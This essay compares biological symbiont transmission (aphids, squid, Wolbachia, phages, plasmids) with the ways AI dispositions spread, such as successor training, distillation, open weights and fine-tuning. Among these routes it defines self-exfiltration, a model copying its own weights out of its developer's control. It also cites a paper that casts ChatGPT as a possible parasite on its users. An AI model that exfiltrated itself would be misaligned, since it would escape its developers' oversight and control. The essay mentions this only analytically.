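# What counts as vertical or horizontal transmission for AI systems

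## Symbionts, hosts and the routes by which AI dispositions are copied

In biology, a symbiont is an organism that lives in or on a host of another species. Biologists call its transmission vertical when it passes from a host to that host's offspring, and horizontal when it passes between hosts that are not parent and offspring. Many biologists expect vertical transmission to favour symbionts that treat their hosts well.

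People also copy AI systems, and with them the systems' habits and preferences. Developers use old models to help train new ones, companies run the same model on many machines, and others download models and alter them. Many people now work with these systems, so it would be useful to know whether the way an AI's habits spread helps predict how it will treat its users.

### Hosts and symbionts

The usual definition of symbiosis goes back to Anton de Bary. Webster (2014), in *Cooperation, communication, and co-evolution*, quotes it as "the living together of two dissimilar organisms", usually in close association and usually with a benefit to at least one of them. This definition covers diseases as well as partnerships, but many biologists reserve the word "symbiont" for microbes that help. Lewin and Khadempour (2026), in *mGem*, recommend "symbiont" as the general word for a microbe of the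 human body until its effect on the host is known. Here, the word has this broader sense. "Host" means only the larger partner, according to Webster.

A parasite benefits while harming its host, a mutualist benefits both itself and its host, and a commensal benefits without affecting its host. Lewin and Khadempour treat these as regions of one spectrum, with commensals in the middle. They note that biologists conventionally assume the microbe always benefits, so its place on the spectrum depends only on what happens to the host. In *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015) define virulence as the reduction in host fitness that infection causes. Fitness here means success in surviving and reproducing. Although it is easy to include in an equation, it is hard to measure, so experimenters often record weight loss or anaemia and assume that these reflect lower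 fitness.

The relationship between the same two organisms can shift between mutualism and parasitism. Corals and jellyfish live on sugars and other products from algae in their tissues, but when the water gets too hot, the algae can turn parasitic. Mycorrhizal fungi, which live on plant roots, generally help the plant, but *Microsporidian coinfection reduces fitness of a fungal pathogen* cites them as a case where the harm outweighs the benefit once nutrients are abundant. *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli* (Shapiro, Williams and Turner, 2016) found that the effect of the virus M13 on bacteria depended on where the bacteria grew. In the small wells of a laboratory plate, infected bacteria outgrew uninfected ones.

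A symbiont can become harmful without changing. *Bifidobacterium*, a gut microbe that biologists normally count as beneficial, occasionally causes disease. Lewin and Khadempour cite work that found no special disease-causing traits in the strains responsible, but the patients were unusually susceptible. Symbionts can also evolve over longer periods. Some cicadas now depend for essential amino acids on fungi whose ancestors were insect parasites. "Mutualist" and "parasite" therefore describe an association under given conditions, and the right label may differ between hosts.

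### How symbionts reach new hosts

*Molecular causes of an evolutionary shift along the parasitism–mutualism continuum* (Herrera, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) defines vertical and horizontal transmission by their relation to host reproduction. In vertical transmission the host's offspring inherit the symbiont from their parent, while in horizontal transmission the symbiont infects new host lines independently of the host's reproduction.

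The bacterium *Buchnera aphidicola* is a standard example of vertical transmission. It lives inside aphids, small insects that feed on plant sap, and makes amino acids that the aphids need but sap lacks. *Vertical Transmission at the Pathogen-Symbiont Interface* (Perreau, Patel and colleagues, 2021) describes how an aphid embryo developing inside its mother engulfs bacteria from her body. Aphids have passed on *Buchnera* in this way for more than 160 million years. Over that time the bacterium has lost much of its genome, and it cannot persist outside an aphid. Aphids, in turn, cannot reproduce without *Buchnera*. An aphid that has no offspring does not pass on its *Buchnera*, and *Further evidence that mechanisms of host/symbiont integration are dissimilar* (Banfill, Wilson and Lu, 2020) describes the bacterium's fitness as tightly coupled to the aphid's.

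Bobtail squid get their symbiont from the sea. The glowing bacterium *Vibrio fischeri* lives in a light organ on the squid's underside, and its light hides the squid's silhouette from predators looking up from below. The bacteria get nutrients and some protection from viruses. Young squid hatch without any of the bacteria. Thieme and Nishiguchi (2026) explain in *Lighting the way* that a juvenile draws in seawater as it breathes, which carries about 200 to 1,500 *Vibrio* cells past the light organ every second, and that as few as five cells can start the association. Chemical barriers keep out almost every other species, and the squid also rejects *V. fischeri* that have lost the ability to glow. Biologists call it partner choice when a host takes up or keeps the more helpful symbionts and refuses the less helpful ones.

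Each dawn, adult squid expel 90 to 95 percent of the contents of their light organs. Septer and Visick (2024), in *Lighting the way*, report that researchers think this seeds the water with bacteria for the next generation. Experiments support the idea, since water from the Hawaiian bay where the squid live held enough bacteria to colonise juveniles and water from offshore did not. Although the bacteria pass from older squid to younger ones, the transmission is still horizontal, because a juvenile takes up bacteria from the water whether or not they came from a parent. *Transmission efficiency drives host–microbe associations* lists uptake from the environment separately from passage between members of the same species, but both count as horizontal here.

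Many symbionts use both routes. *Parachlamydia acanthamoebae*, a relative of the bacteria that cause chlamydia in humans, lives inside single-celled amoebae. It alternates between a form that multiplies inside the amoeba but does not infect new ones and a form that survives outside and can infect, but cannot multiply there. Transmission is vertical when an amoeba divides and its daughter cells inherit the bacteria, and horizontal when the infectious form escapes into the water and enters an unrelated amoeba. Herrera and colleagues could push the bacterium towards either route in the laboratory. They favoured vertical transmission by removing the escaped bacteria every day and adding no new amoebae, and horizontal transmission by collecting the escaped bacteria every week, giving them fresh amoebae and discarding the old ones. A symbiont's transmission mode can thus depend on its circumstances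 as well as its species.

It is harder to say how common each mode is. *Reconstitution and Transmission of Gut Microbiomes and Their Genes between Generations* reports a review of 528 symbioses, of which 43 percent were strictly vertical, 21 percent strictly horizontal and 36 percent mixed. The reviewer suspected that a lack of data had made the mixed share too low. Cressler and colleagues hold that almost all parasites that pass from parent to offspring can also spread horizontally. Pure cases like *Buchnera* help define the terms, but they may not be typical.

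### What an AI system's dispositions are

An AI system's disposition is a stable tendency in how it behaves. It may be a habit, such as agreeing with whatever the user has just written, or a preference for one way of writing code over another. It may also look like a goal, if the system keeps steering towards the same result in different situations. A system can have dispositions whether or not it feels or intends anything.

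An AI model is one component of an AI system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distinction with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. At the core of a model are its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples, largely from the internet, and later stages refine its behaviour, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. The resulting tendencies are stored in the weights, so an exact copy of the weights has the same tendencies.

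Other dispositions are stored outside the weights. A company can put written instructions, called a prompt, before the user's input, and the same model will then behave as a cheerful shop assistant or a terse programmer. Many systems also have a memory, made up of notes from earlier sessions that the software feeds back to the model later. Bengio and colleagues list memory among the tools that developers give to AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision. If a habit comes from a prompt or a memory file, deleting the text can end it, and pasting the text into another system can start it there.

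*Buchnera* and *V. fischeri* are transmitted as whole living cells, whereas an AI's disposition can be passed on either in a complete copy of the model or in a page of text without the model.

### The routes

In successor training, a developer uses an older model to make a new one. The developer may continue training from the older model's weights, or may have the older model write or grade the new model's training material.

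Distillation trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". The student's developer needs only those outputs, so the method works even when the teacher's weights are secret. It can also work with little data. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading models.

Companies routinely copy a model's weights to serve users. They load identical copies onto many machines and let customers use the model over the internet, while keeping control of the weights.

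In an open-weight release, a developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and change them. The developer cannot call the copies back.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. When people other than the original developer fine-tune a model for their own purposes, they may strengthen some of its dispositions and remove others.

Self-exfiltration would be a model's copying its own weights out of its developer's control, for instance to a rented server.

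Dispositions can also spread through text. A system's output may end up in another system's prompt or memory, or on a web page that a developer later collects as training data. Users also share prompts that produce a manner they like.

The routes can overlap. A developer may use distillation to train a successor, and third-party fine-tuning often starts from an open-weight release. The routes also differ in who, if anyone, decides to copy. A developer chooses to train a successor, and a downloader chooses to take a copy. In self-exfiltration, the model copies its own weights. Text can also pass on a disposition without anyone intending it.

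### The question

Other writers have applied the vocabulary of symbiosis to AI. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) proposes "conditional mutualism" as a framework for relations between people and AI systems. People rely on the systems for things like memory and prediction, and the systems depend on people and their institutions for data, energy, maintenance and legal permission. The paper does not assume that this cooperation is stable, since mutualisms in nature rarely are by default. *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (2025) models one person working with one machine in one environment. The machine learns about the environment through the person's prompts, its answers become more plausible, and the person gradually loses the ability to work effectively with the environment. The paper classes that outcome as characteristic of parasitism, but the model does not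 establish that ChatGPT's users lose this ability.

Both papers concern what the partners do for or to each other. Transmission is a separate question, and a model with only one human can't address it because the machine has no second host to reach. In biology the two questions are connected. Leeks, dos Santos and West (2019), in *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts*, report evidence that symbionts which pass to their hosts' offspring tend to provide greater benefits than symbionts which spread horizontally. There are well-known exceptions. Shapiro and Turner (2014), in *The impact of transmission mode on the evolution of benefits*, list many helpful symbionts that regularly spread horizontally, including the squid's *V. fischeri*.

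Transmission mode may help to predict how a symbiont treats its host, but calling an AI route "vertical" or "horizontal" doesn't establish that it resembles that mode in symbionts or that the prediction applies to it. Successor training can be called vertical in the sense that one model descends from another, but biologists use the word differently for symbionts. In the aphid's case, the offspring that matter are those of the aphid, which is the host. If the people who use an AI are its hosts, a new model trained from an old one is the symbiont's offspring, and the users may have had no part in producing it.

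## When transmission from parent to offspring favours helpful symbionts

### Why a shared fate might favour helping

Suppose a bacterium can reach new hosts only by passing from a mother insect to her young. Its descendants can then live in only as many new hosts as she has young, and if she has none, they die with her. Suppose a mutation makes the bacterium produce more of a nutrient the insect lacks. Insects with the mutant bacterium leave more young, the young inherit it, and over the generations it becomes more common. A mutation that weakened the insect would become rarer for the same reason.

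A bacterium that spreads through water is in a different position. Its descendants can settle in the young of any insect nearby, so the fertility of its present host matters little to it. Harming that host may even pay. Cressler and colleagues explain the standard reasoning with a formula for the number of new infections that one infected host causes:

new infections = (transmission rate × number of uninfected hosts) ÷ (ordinary death rate + death rate from infection + recovery rate)

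The first bracket gives how fast the infection spreads, and the second determines how long it lasts. Parasites that multiply faster inside a host usually spread faster but also kill the host sooner, which biologists call the transmission–virulence trade-off. The least harmful parasite may therefore leave fewer descendants than one that does some damage. Most theory about the evolution of virulence depends on this trade-off, although Cressler and colleagues found surprisingly few experiments that demonstrate it, and few of those measured the rates in the formula.

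Vertical transmission makes harming the host worse for the symbiont, since a dead or infertile host cannot pass it on. The shared-fate explanation is that inherited symbionts evolve to be helpful because they do well only when their host reproduces.

### Why relatedness might matter instead

A host usually carries many symbionts, which compete with one another. If several unrelated strains live in one insect, they all benefit when any of them makes the nutrient the insect lacks. A strain that makes none saves energy, so it grows faster than the others and makes up more of the symbionts passed to the next generation. Helpful strains can therefore become rarer inside every host, even though hosts full of helpful strains do best.

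The problem disappears if the symbionts in a host are all copies of one another, because the bacteria that benefit from the nutrient then carry the same genes as the bacteria that made it. Biologists measure this with relatedness, which compares the genetic similarity of symbionts sharing a host with that of the population at large. Clones have a relatedness of 1, and symbionts no more alike than random members of the population have a relatedness of 0. In *A kin selection model for the evolution of virulence*, Frank used the relatedness of parasites infecting the same host to predict how much harm they should do. Conventional models predict more harm when relatedness is low. In *Kin Selection and Parasite Evolution*, Chao, Hanley and colleagues trace that prediction to an assumption about the kind of selection at work, and find that when they relax this assumption, low relatedness can also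 lead to less harm.

Vertical transmission tends to make the symbionts within a host more closely related. Each offspring receives only some of its mother's symbionts, so strains disappear by chance, and no new ones arrive from outside to replace them. After enough generations, all the symbionts in a family line descend from a single ancestor. Horizontal transmission mixes unrelated strains. Inherited symbionts might therefore be more helpful simply because they have fewer unrelated competitors.

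Earlier models could not show whether transmission mode or relatedness mattered more. As Leeks and colleagues point out, some models that emphasised transmission mode allowed only one strain per host, which rules out conflict between symbionts. Models that varied relatedness usually left out transmission routes.

### A model that includes both

Leeks and colleagues built a model in which both explanations could operate. The symbionts cannot reproduce outside a host. Each one puts a fraction of its resources, x, into a service that helps the host, such as making a nutrient, and the rest into its own growth. The fitness of one symbiont, W, is:

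W = (1 − λ) × [(1 − xᵢ)/(1 − x_g)] × [s(x_g)/s(x̄)] × [f(x_g)/f(x̄)] + λ × [(1 − xᵢ)/(1 − x_g)] × [s(x_g)/s(x̄)]

Here λ is the share of transmission that is horizontal, from 0 (wholly vertical) to 1 (wholly horizontal). The symbiont's own investment in its host is xᵢ, the average among the symbionts in that host is x_g, and the average in the whole population is x̄. The host's chance of surviving to maturity is s(x), and its fecundity, the number of offspring it has if it survives, is f(x).

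The bracket with 1 − xᵢ in the numerator describes competition inside the host. It exceeds 1 when a symbiont invests less than its neighbours and so outgrows them. The survival bracket appears in both halves of the equation, because a host that dies young transmits symbionts by neither route. The fecundity bracket appears only in the vertical half. Horizontally transmitted symbionts can enter the offspring of any host, so they gain nothing extra when their own host has many offspring.

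To solve the model, Leeks and colleagues set s(x) = xˢ and f(x) = xᶠ. The exponents s and f say how steeply survival and fecundity rise with the symbionts' help. If both are 1, twice as much help means twice the survival and twice the fecundity. The researchers then looked for the investment x* at which a mutant that gave slightly more or slightly less would do no better. Writing R for relatedness and A for s + f(1 − λ), their condition comes to:

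(1 − R)/(1 − x*) = R × A/x*

The left side is the growth a symbiont loses to unrelated competitors by helping its host. The right side is the gain from a healthier host, weighted by the relatedness, R, of the symbionts that share it. If the symbionts are clones, R is 1 and the left side is zero.

Relatedness itself depends on transmission. Let k be the number of symbionts that found the population in each new host. Pick two symbionts at random from that host, allowing the same one to come up twice. With probability 1/k they trace back to the same founder. If they trace back to different founders, those founders are related only if they came together from the parent, which happens with probability 1 − λ. This gives R = 1/k + (1 − 1/k)(1 − λ)R, and solving for R gives R = 1/(1 + λ(k − 1)). Putting this into the condition above yields the equilibrium:

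x* = A / (A + λ(k − 1)), where A = s + f(1 − λ)

The table works this out for s = f = 1.

| Horizontal share, λ | Founders per host, k | Relatedness, R | Investment in the host, x* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With five founders, cooperation falls from 1 to 0.2 as transmission goes from wholly vertical to wholly horizontal. Most of that fall comes from falling relatedness (R). If R stayed at 0.2, cooperation would be 0.2 under horizontal transmission and only 0.33 under vertical transmission. That difference is the direct effect of sharing the host's reproductive fate.

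In the last row, cooperation is back at 1 even though transmission is wholly horizontal. Each host has a single founder, so all its symbionts are clones and no competitor can exploit the helpful ones. The symbionts still gain from helping because a host has to survive before they can spread from it.

That result depends on the model's assumptions that symbionts gain from faster growth only by outcompeting others in the same host, and that a group that grows faster as a whole does not infect more hosts. Under the transmission–virulence trade-off, a faster-growing group does infect more hosts, and even a strain alone in its host can evolve to be harmful. Ghodsi and Wild (2025), in *Virulence and Vertically Transmitted Pathogens*, model a pathogen with one strain per host whose transmission rate rises by n percent for every 1 percent rise in the death rate it causes. With no vertical transmission,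 the pathogen evolves until the chance that an infected host dies of the infection equals n. If n is 0.4, the infection kills 40 percent of the hosts that catch it. High relatedness removes the conflict among symbionts, but they can still gain from growth that harms the host.

The values of 1 in the table are also idealised. A symbiont at x* = 1 would put all its resources into its host and none into its own growth, which no real organism could do. The model permits this because growth counts only relative to neighbours, so if neighbouring clones all stop growing, none is at a disadvantage. Real symbionts also mutate, so no family line stays perfectly clonal. x* never reaches 0 because the chosen survival function gives a host no chance of surviving without help.

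Leeks and colleagues found that, across the model's whole range, a small change in relatedness usually affected cooperation more than an equally small change in λ. λ could have the larger effect only when more than three quarters of transmission was horizontal, f was more than four times s, and relatedness was neither 0 nor 1. When they let λ change relatedness, as in the table, λ affected cooperation mainly through relatedness, except in some cases where most transmission was horizontal and help raised fecundity faster than survival.

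They also simulated individual hosts and symbionts. Some populations settled at the predicted level of cooperation, but others split into strains that cooperated to different degrees. In one run, cooperation settled near 0.25 before the population divided into more and less helpful strains between generations 2,500 and 5,000. The researchers suggest that hosts carrying only unhelpful strains tend to die, so unhelpful strains survive mostly in hosts they share with helpful ones, where they benefit from cooperation without contributing as much. Helpful strains more often share hosts with other helpful strains. A population with a single mix of vertical and horizontal transmission can therefore contain both very helpful symbionts and nearly useless ones.

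### What experiments and comparisons have found

Herrera and colleagues kept up their two laboratory regimes for 14 months, forcing the amoeba symbiont *Parachlamydia* to spread vertically in one (about 525 generations) and horizontally in the other (about 560). They then put bacteria from each regime into fresh amoebae and measured how fast the amoebae multiplied over a week. Amoebae with the horizontally transmitted bacteria grew at roughly half the rate of uninfected ones, while those with the vertically transmitted bacteria grew at a rate statistically indistinguishable from that of uninfected ones.

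The test amoebae had not taken part in the experiment, so the bacteria must account for the difference. Those from the horizontal regime had become better at infection, and six hours after exposure the amoebae contained twice as many of them. Selection seems to have acted mainly on variation already present in the founding population. Of the 1,436 genetic variants in that population, 1,161 became markedly more common under horizontal than under vertical transmission.

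The experiment supports the usual expectation about harm, but it showed only that the vertically transmitted bacteria were harmless, not that they helped their hosts. It also leaves open which explanation is right, because the regimes probably differed in how related the bacteria were as well as in transmission route. Pooling escaped bacteria each week in the horizontal regime probably mixed strains that would have stayed apart if each had passed only to its host's daughter cells.

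In *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence* (2017), Fisher, Henry and colleagues gathered published experiments on 106 symbioses between bacteria and hosts that included insects, plants, fungi and worms. In each experiment, researchers had removed the symbiont and measured the change in the host's fitness. Hosts lost 52 percent of their fitness on average without a vertically transmitted symbiont, and 21 percent without a horizontally transmitted one. The gap was widest for symbionts that supply nutrients, where the losses were 61 and 19 percent.

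Related species tend to resemble one another, so Fisher and colleagues also estimated the gap after allowing for shared ancestry. Using the symbionts' family tree, they found a gap of about 37 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent credible interval from 68 points in the expected direction to 8 points in the opposite direction. The study measures dependence, which is not quite the same as benefit. A host that has lost the ability to make a nutrient will suffer badly without its symbiont, even if its ancestors managed well alone. Because the sample included only bacteria with a reported benefit, it can't show how often inherited symbionts are harmful.

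Individual species can differ greatly from the average. The giant tubeworm *Riftia pachyptila* cannot live without bacteria that each generation picks up from the sea. Aphids reliably inherit the defensive bacterium *Regiella insecticola*, but removing it has caused them no appreciable loss of fitness.

Experiments are quicker with phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. An early example is *Selection of benevolence in a host–parasite system* (Bull, Molineux and Rice, 1991). *Vertical transmission does not always lead to benign pathogen–host associations* (Shillcock, Úbeda and Wild, 2023) cites it among experiments in which phages and bacteria became more benevolent partners only when the researchers limited horizontal transmission.

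The phage M13 behaved less predictably. Shapiro and colleagues grew infected bacteria in small wells, where the phage initially helped them, and moved a sample to fresh wells 20 times. They ran 18 populations under each of four treatments. In three of the treatments, they added uninfected bacteria at each transfer to make up 0, 1 or 50 percent of the population. In the fourth, they moved only the phage, to entirely new hosts. Bacteria newly infected with this wholly horizontal phage grew no differently from bacteria carrying the original phage, although the usual expectation is that it should have become the most harmful.

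Populations with 1 percent new hosts grew fastest and were the only ones that grew significantly faster than the original infected bacteria. However, both the bacteria and the phage had evolved, and the differences among the treatments with 0, 1 and 50 percent new hosts were not significant. The phages from these three treatments slowed the growth of the original bacteria, but not of the bacteria they had evolved with. A symbiont that benefits the hosts it evolved with can apparently still be a parasite of others.

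The researchers could no longer recover any phage from 15 of the 18 populations that received no new hosts. They thought the most likely explanation was imperfect inheritance. When an infected bacterium divides, one daughter cell sometimes gets no copy of the phage, and without new infections these losses accumulate. They calculated that a helpful phage could disappear even if more than 90 percent of daughter cells inherited it. Cressler and colleagues give the same risk of extinction as the theoretical reason why purely vertical transmission is rare among parasites.

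The supply of uninfected hosts can also change which strain does best. Cressler and colleagues describe an experiment with two strains of another phage. One spread mostly horizontally and killed its hosts, while the other spread mostly by inheritance. The lethal strain dominated early in the epidemic, when uninfected bacteria were plentiful, but the inherited strain took over as those bacteria ran out.

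### Hosts that choose

Bobtail squid reject *Vibrio fischeri* that cannot glow, so glowing benefits the squid and also helps the bacteria spread. Shapiro and Turner examined three ways this link can arise. The first is partner choice, and the second is a gene that affects both how infectious the symbiont is and how much it benefits the host. The third is a symbiont that feeds on its host's waste, so eating more lets it multiply more and leaves the host cleaner.

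In one model of partner choice, a symbiont's chance of entering a new host rises with the ratio of its benefits to its costs, but providing benefits reduces the number of offspring it can produce. As hosts become choosier, symbionts evolve to provide more benefits. A larger supply of uninfected hosts also strengthens selection for benefits, because more hosts are available to accept a symbiont.

Vertical transmission raises the level at which benefits would eventually settle, but it weakens selection towards that level because it leaves fewer uninfected hosts. If the symbiont's physiology caps its benefits below that level, vertical transmission only slows their rise to the cap. In the waste-eating version of the model, more vertical transmission also narrows the range of starting points from which a mutualism can evolve. All three versions assume one symbiont per host, so they leave out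 the competition within hosts that was so important in Leeks and colleagues' model.

Shapiro and Turner knew of no natural symbiosis that combines partner choice with direct vertical transmission. One possible reason is that an embryo that inherits its mother's symbionts has no alternatives to choose from.

### Hosts that fight back

The models described so far let only the symbiont evolve, but Shillcock and colleagues let the host evolve too. In their model, a pathogen that evolves to kill hosts at a higher rate also spreads faster horizontally. The host can evolve to clear the infection faster, but this uses up resources, so an infected host that recovers quickly has fewer young. An infected parent passes the infection to each of its young with a fixed probability.

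Raising the probability that offspring inherit an infection favours less harmful pathogens, for the reasons given in the shared-fate explanation. It also makes infection worse for the host, because more of its offspring are infected and do less well. Selection then favours hosts that recover faster. Faster recovery leaves a slow-spreading pathogen little time to reach other hosts, which favours pathogens that exploit their hosts more aggressively. The hosts may respond by evolving still faster recovery. Shillcock and colleagues compared infections that offspring always inherit with infections they never inherit. Where a stable outcome existed, the death rate was higher when offspring always inherited the infection.

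The escalation is less likely when harming hosts does little to speed up horizontal spread, when recovery is a heavy burden on the host, or when the host population grows fast. If both sides start out mild, they may also become milder together. The result also depends on how harm is measured. Vertical transmission could raise the death rate from infection and the host's total loss of fitness above their levels without it, but it almost never raised the chance that an infected host would die of its infection, which also depends on how quickly hosts recover.

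A further dispute concerns whether immune defences burden healthy hosts as well as infected ones. Ghodsi and Wild report that a 2025 model by Brotman and Wild reached the opposite conclusion, that vertical transmission never makes the disease worse. In that model, immune defences burdened every host, and crowding limited the host population. Shillcock and colleagues had applied the burden only to infected hosts and had left out crowding. Ghodsi and Wild kept the crowding but applied the burden only to infected hosts, and found that vertical transmission could again increase harm. The burden of immunity on healthy hosts therefore seems to matter more than crowding.

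Experimental evidence covers only part of this sequence. Shillcock and colleagues cite 2014 work by Pagán and colleagues in which vertical transmission made a plant virus less virulent but also led the plants to evolve greater resistance. The later step, in which the pathogen responds by becoming more harmful, remains a prediction. The models apply best to long associations in which host and pathogen evolve at similar speeds. If the symbiont evolves much faster than its host, the simpler models in which the host does not evolve are more appropriate.

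### *Wolbachia* and the host's daughters

*Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives in the cells of insects, woodlice and other arthropods, passes from mothers to their offspring but doesn't need its host to do well in every respect. Braquart-Varnier, Raimond and colleagues (2015), in *The Hematopoietic Organ*, cite an estimate that it may infect around half of all land arthropod species. It also moves between species fairly often, which helps explain why it infects so many.

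Mothers transmit *Wolbachia* to their offspring, but sons normally don't pass it on. The bacterium spreads by manipulating its hosts' reproduction, either raising the proportion of females or giving infected females an advantage over uninfected ones. In the common woodlouse *Armadillidium vulgare*, one strain turns would-be males into females. The woodlouse can pass on its genes through both sons and daughters, but *Wolbachia* benefits only from daughters.

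This is consistent with the shared-fate argument because *Wolbachia* depends only on its host's reproduction through females. Selection has favoured it for increasing female reproduction at the expense of male reproduction. Fisher and colleagues excluded such manipulators from their comparison.

### Coupling

All these cases depend on coupling, the degree to which a lineage's persistence rises and falls with the success of a named host. A lineage is a line of descendants that share inherited traits or, for AI, a set of copies and successors that share inherited dispositions.

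The model by Leeks and colleagues shows why transmission mode is an imperfect sign of coupling. The quantity A = s + f(1 − λ) measures how strongly a symbiont's success responds to help for its host. With s = f = 1, it falls from 2 under wholly vertical transmission (λ = 0) to 1 under wholly horizontal transmission (λ = 1). It stays above 0 because the symbiont still depends on its host's survival. Partner choice can also couple a horizontally transmitted symbiont to its host, by making entry depend on usefulness the host can detect. The squid's choice rewards bacteria for glowing, but not for every benefit they might provide.

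Any measure of how closely a symbiont's success depends on its host's must also define which host and what kind of success. The virus M13 evolved to suit the bacteria it lived with, but the evolved virus harmed the ancestral bacteria. *Wolbachia* persists through a woodlouse's daughters, so counting all offspring would miss the conflict over sons.

Strong coupling between a symbiont's success and its host's doesn't guarantee help, because a lineage can benefit from a thriving host while other lineages do the helping. In the worked example, five unrelated symbionts start the population in each host, and all transmission is horizontal. Each symbiont does better if its host survives, but they evolve to put only a fifth of their resources into helping it.

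## Three meanings of "vertical"

The shared-fate explanation concerns symbionts that pass down a host's family line. Geneticists and people who study culture also use the term "vertical transmission", but they mean different things by "parent" and "offspring".

### Descent, symbiosis and culture

In the descent sense, an entity gets its traits from the entity that produced it, as when a bacterium divides and each daughter cell inherits its genes. Horizontal gene transfer, by contrast, is defined in *Horizontal Gene Transfer Contributes to Plant Evolution* as acquiring genetic material from another organism without being its offspring. Burmeister (2015), in *Horizontal Gene Transfer*, lists three ways bacteria do this: they take up DNA from their surroundings, receive it directly from another cell, or get it through a virus. A gene acquired horizontally usually then passes vertically to the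 recipient's descendants. *Genetic exchange in eukaryotes through horizontal transfer* counts a transfer only if those descendants inherit the new DNA.

Several comparisons between AI and evolution use the descent sense. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) compares training a model on one earlier model's outputs to asexual reproduction, and merging, which averages the weights of two or more models, to sexual reproduction. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports that the biologist Eörs Szathmáry and his co-authors suggested an AI could find and incorporate useful code from elsewhere, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other lineages.

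In the symbiosis sense, already used for aphids and squid, the parents and offspring are the hosts. *Ecology and evolution of facilitation among symbionts* defines transmission mode by the relationship between hosts, so the physical path matters less. For example, firebug mothers smear bacteria on the outside of their eggs, and the young swallow the bacteria after hatching, which *Can a Symbiont (Also) Be Food?* counts as vertical transmission.

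The cultural sense comes from the geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, who published their first models of cultural inheritance in 1973 and a book, *Cultural Transmission and Evolution*, in 1981. In their scheme, summarised in *COVID-19 vaccination attitudes and uptake*, transmission is vertical when children learn from their parents, oblique when they learn from other adults, and horizontal when people learn from peers. *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024) explains that one of the 1973 models treated genes and learning as separate processes because either can make children resemble their parents.

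Cavalli-Sforza and his colleagues later surveyed students, their parents and their friends. *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* reports that students resembled their parents most in religion (a correlation of 0.57) and less in politics (0.32). Usage is not entirely settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* calls learning from peers and authority figures oblique, but an earlier version of the entry called it horizontal.

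A child who catches a cold from a teacher has a horizontally transmitted infection, but a lesson from the same teacher is oblique transmission.

### Influenza

A flu virus makes the cells it infects produce copies of it, so every flu virus descends from an earlier one. In *Competition between transmission lineages mediated by human mobility shapes seasonal influenza epidemics* (2025), de Jong, Conlan and colleagues used 30,508 genomes from routine US surveillance between 2014 and 2023. They sorted about four fifths of the viruses into 3,842 lineages and think it plausible that each began with a single virus from abroad.

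They also studied how two lineages of one flu subtype spread in the winter of 2018–19, apparently from Georgia and Nebraska. A simulation in which commuters carried the viruses between states reproduced the pattern closely, while one based on air travel did much worse. People who infect one another on such journeys need not be related. A pregnant woman can pass the virus to her fetus, but *Safety and Efficacy of Antiviral Drugs and Vaccines in Pregnant Women* describes this as rare. Parents also infect their children at home, but through the air, as they would anyone else in the room.

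Influenza is therefore vertical in the descent sense every time it multiplies, and almost always horizontal in the symbiosis sense. A new flu virus can also have two parents, because when two strains infect the same cell, their genes can mix. *Viral Phylodynamics* explains that this process, called reassortment, occasionally brings genes from pig and bird viruses into human flu. According to *A brief history of bird flu*, reassortment of the genes for surface proteins is very common among bird viruses but generally uncommon in human lineages. Reassortment doesn't change how the infected people are related, since both parents are viruses.

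Biologists often infer a symbiont's transmission mode by comparing its family tree with its host's. If symbionts pass only from parent to offspring, the trees should match. *Endosymbiont population genomics sheds light on transmission mode, partner specificity, and stability* found that they did not match in the scaly-foot snail, which suggests that the snails pick up their bacteria horizontally. It also found bacteria around the snails' egg cells, so mothers may pass some on. The bacteria's tree alone could not have shown how they were transmitted, because they would have a family tree under either mode.

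If we know only that a developer trained model B from model A, we know how the models are related, but not who used them or whether B's users had any connection with A's. Similarly, knowing that one flu virus produced another isn't enough to tell us who caught them or whether those people had any connection.

### Plasmids, teachers and new versions

A plasmid is a piece of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium, separately from the chromosome. The table compares a plasmid's move to an unrelated cell with three cases that involve people. It treats the idea or the AI as the symbiont and people as the hosts, although what counts as an AI's host is debatable.

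| Case | Descent sense | Symbiosis sense | Cultural sense | Does shared fate favour benign behaviour? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A bacterium passes a plasmid to an unrelated cell | Vertical for the plasmid, horizontal for the receiving cell | Horizontal | Does not apply | Only weakly |
| A teacher passes an idea to a pupil | Vertical for the idea, horizontal for the pupil | Horizontal | Oblique | Only weakly |
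| A company sends a new model version to all existing users | Vertical, if the company made it from the old version | Horizontal at most | Vertical only if the old model counts as a parent | No |
| Parents copy their personal AI to their child's device | Vertical | Vertical | Vertical, if the child learns from it what the parents taught it | Yes, if this is the main route |

The plasmid has two entries under descent, one for the plasmid itself and one for the cell that receives it. The new plasmid is a copy of the old one, but the receiving cell gets genes from a cell that is not its parent. When the receiving cell divides, its daughters normally inherit the plasmid, and that transmission is vertical in the symbiosis sense too.

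The prediction about benign behaviour applies to plasmids with almost no change. *A mathematician's guide to plasmids* divides a plasmid's fitness into a vertical part, which depends directly on the host's fitness, and a horizontal part, which depends on it less. Suppose that cells without the plasmid multiply at rate g, that the plasmid slows its carriers to g − c, and that each carrier infects new cells at rate h. The number of carriers then grows at rate g − c + h. A rare plasmid becomes more common if h is greater than c, so it can spread even while slowing its host. If h is zero, the plasmid can become more common only if c is negative, that is, if it speeds up the host's growth.

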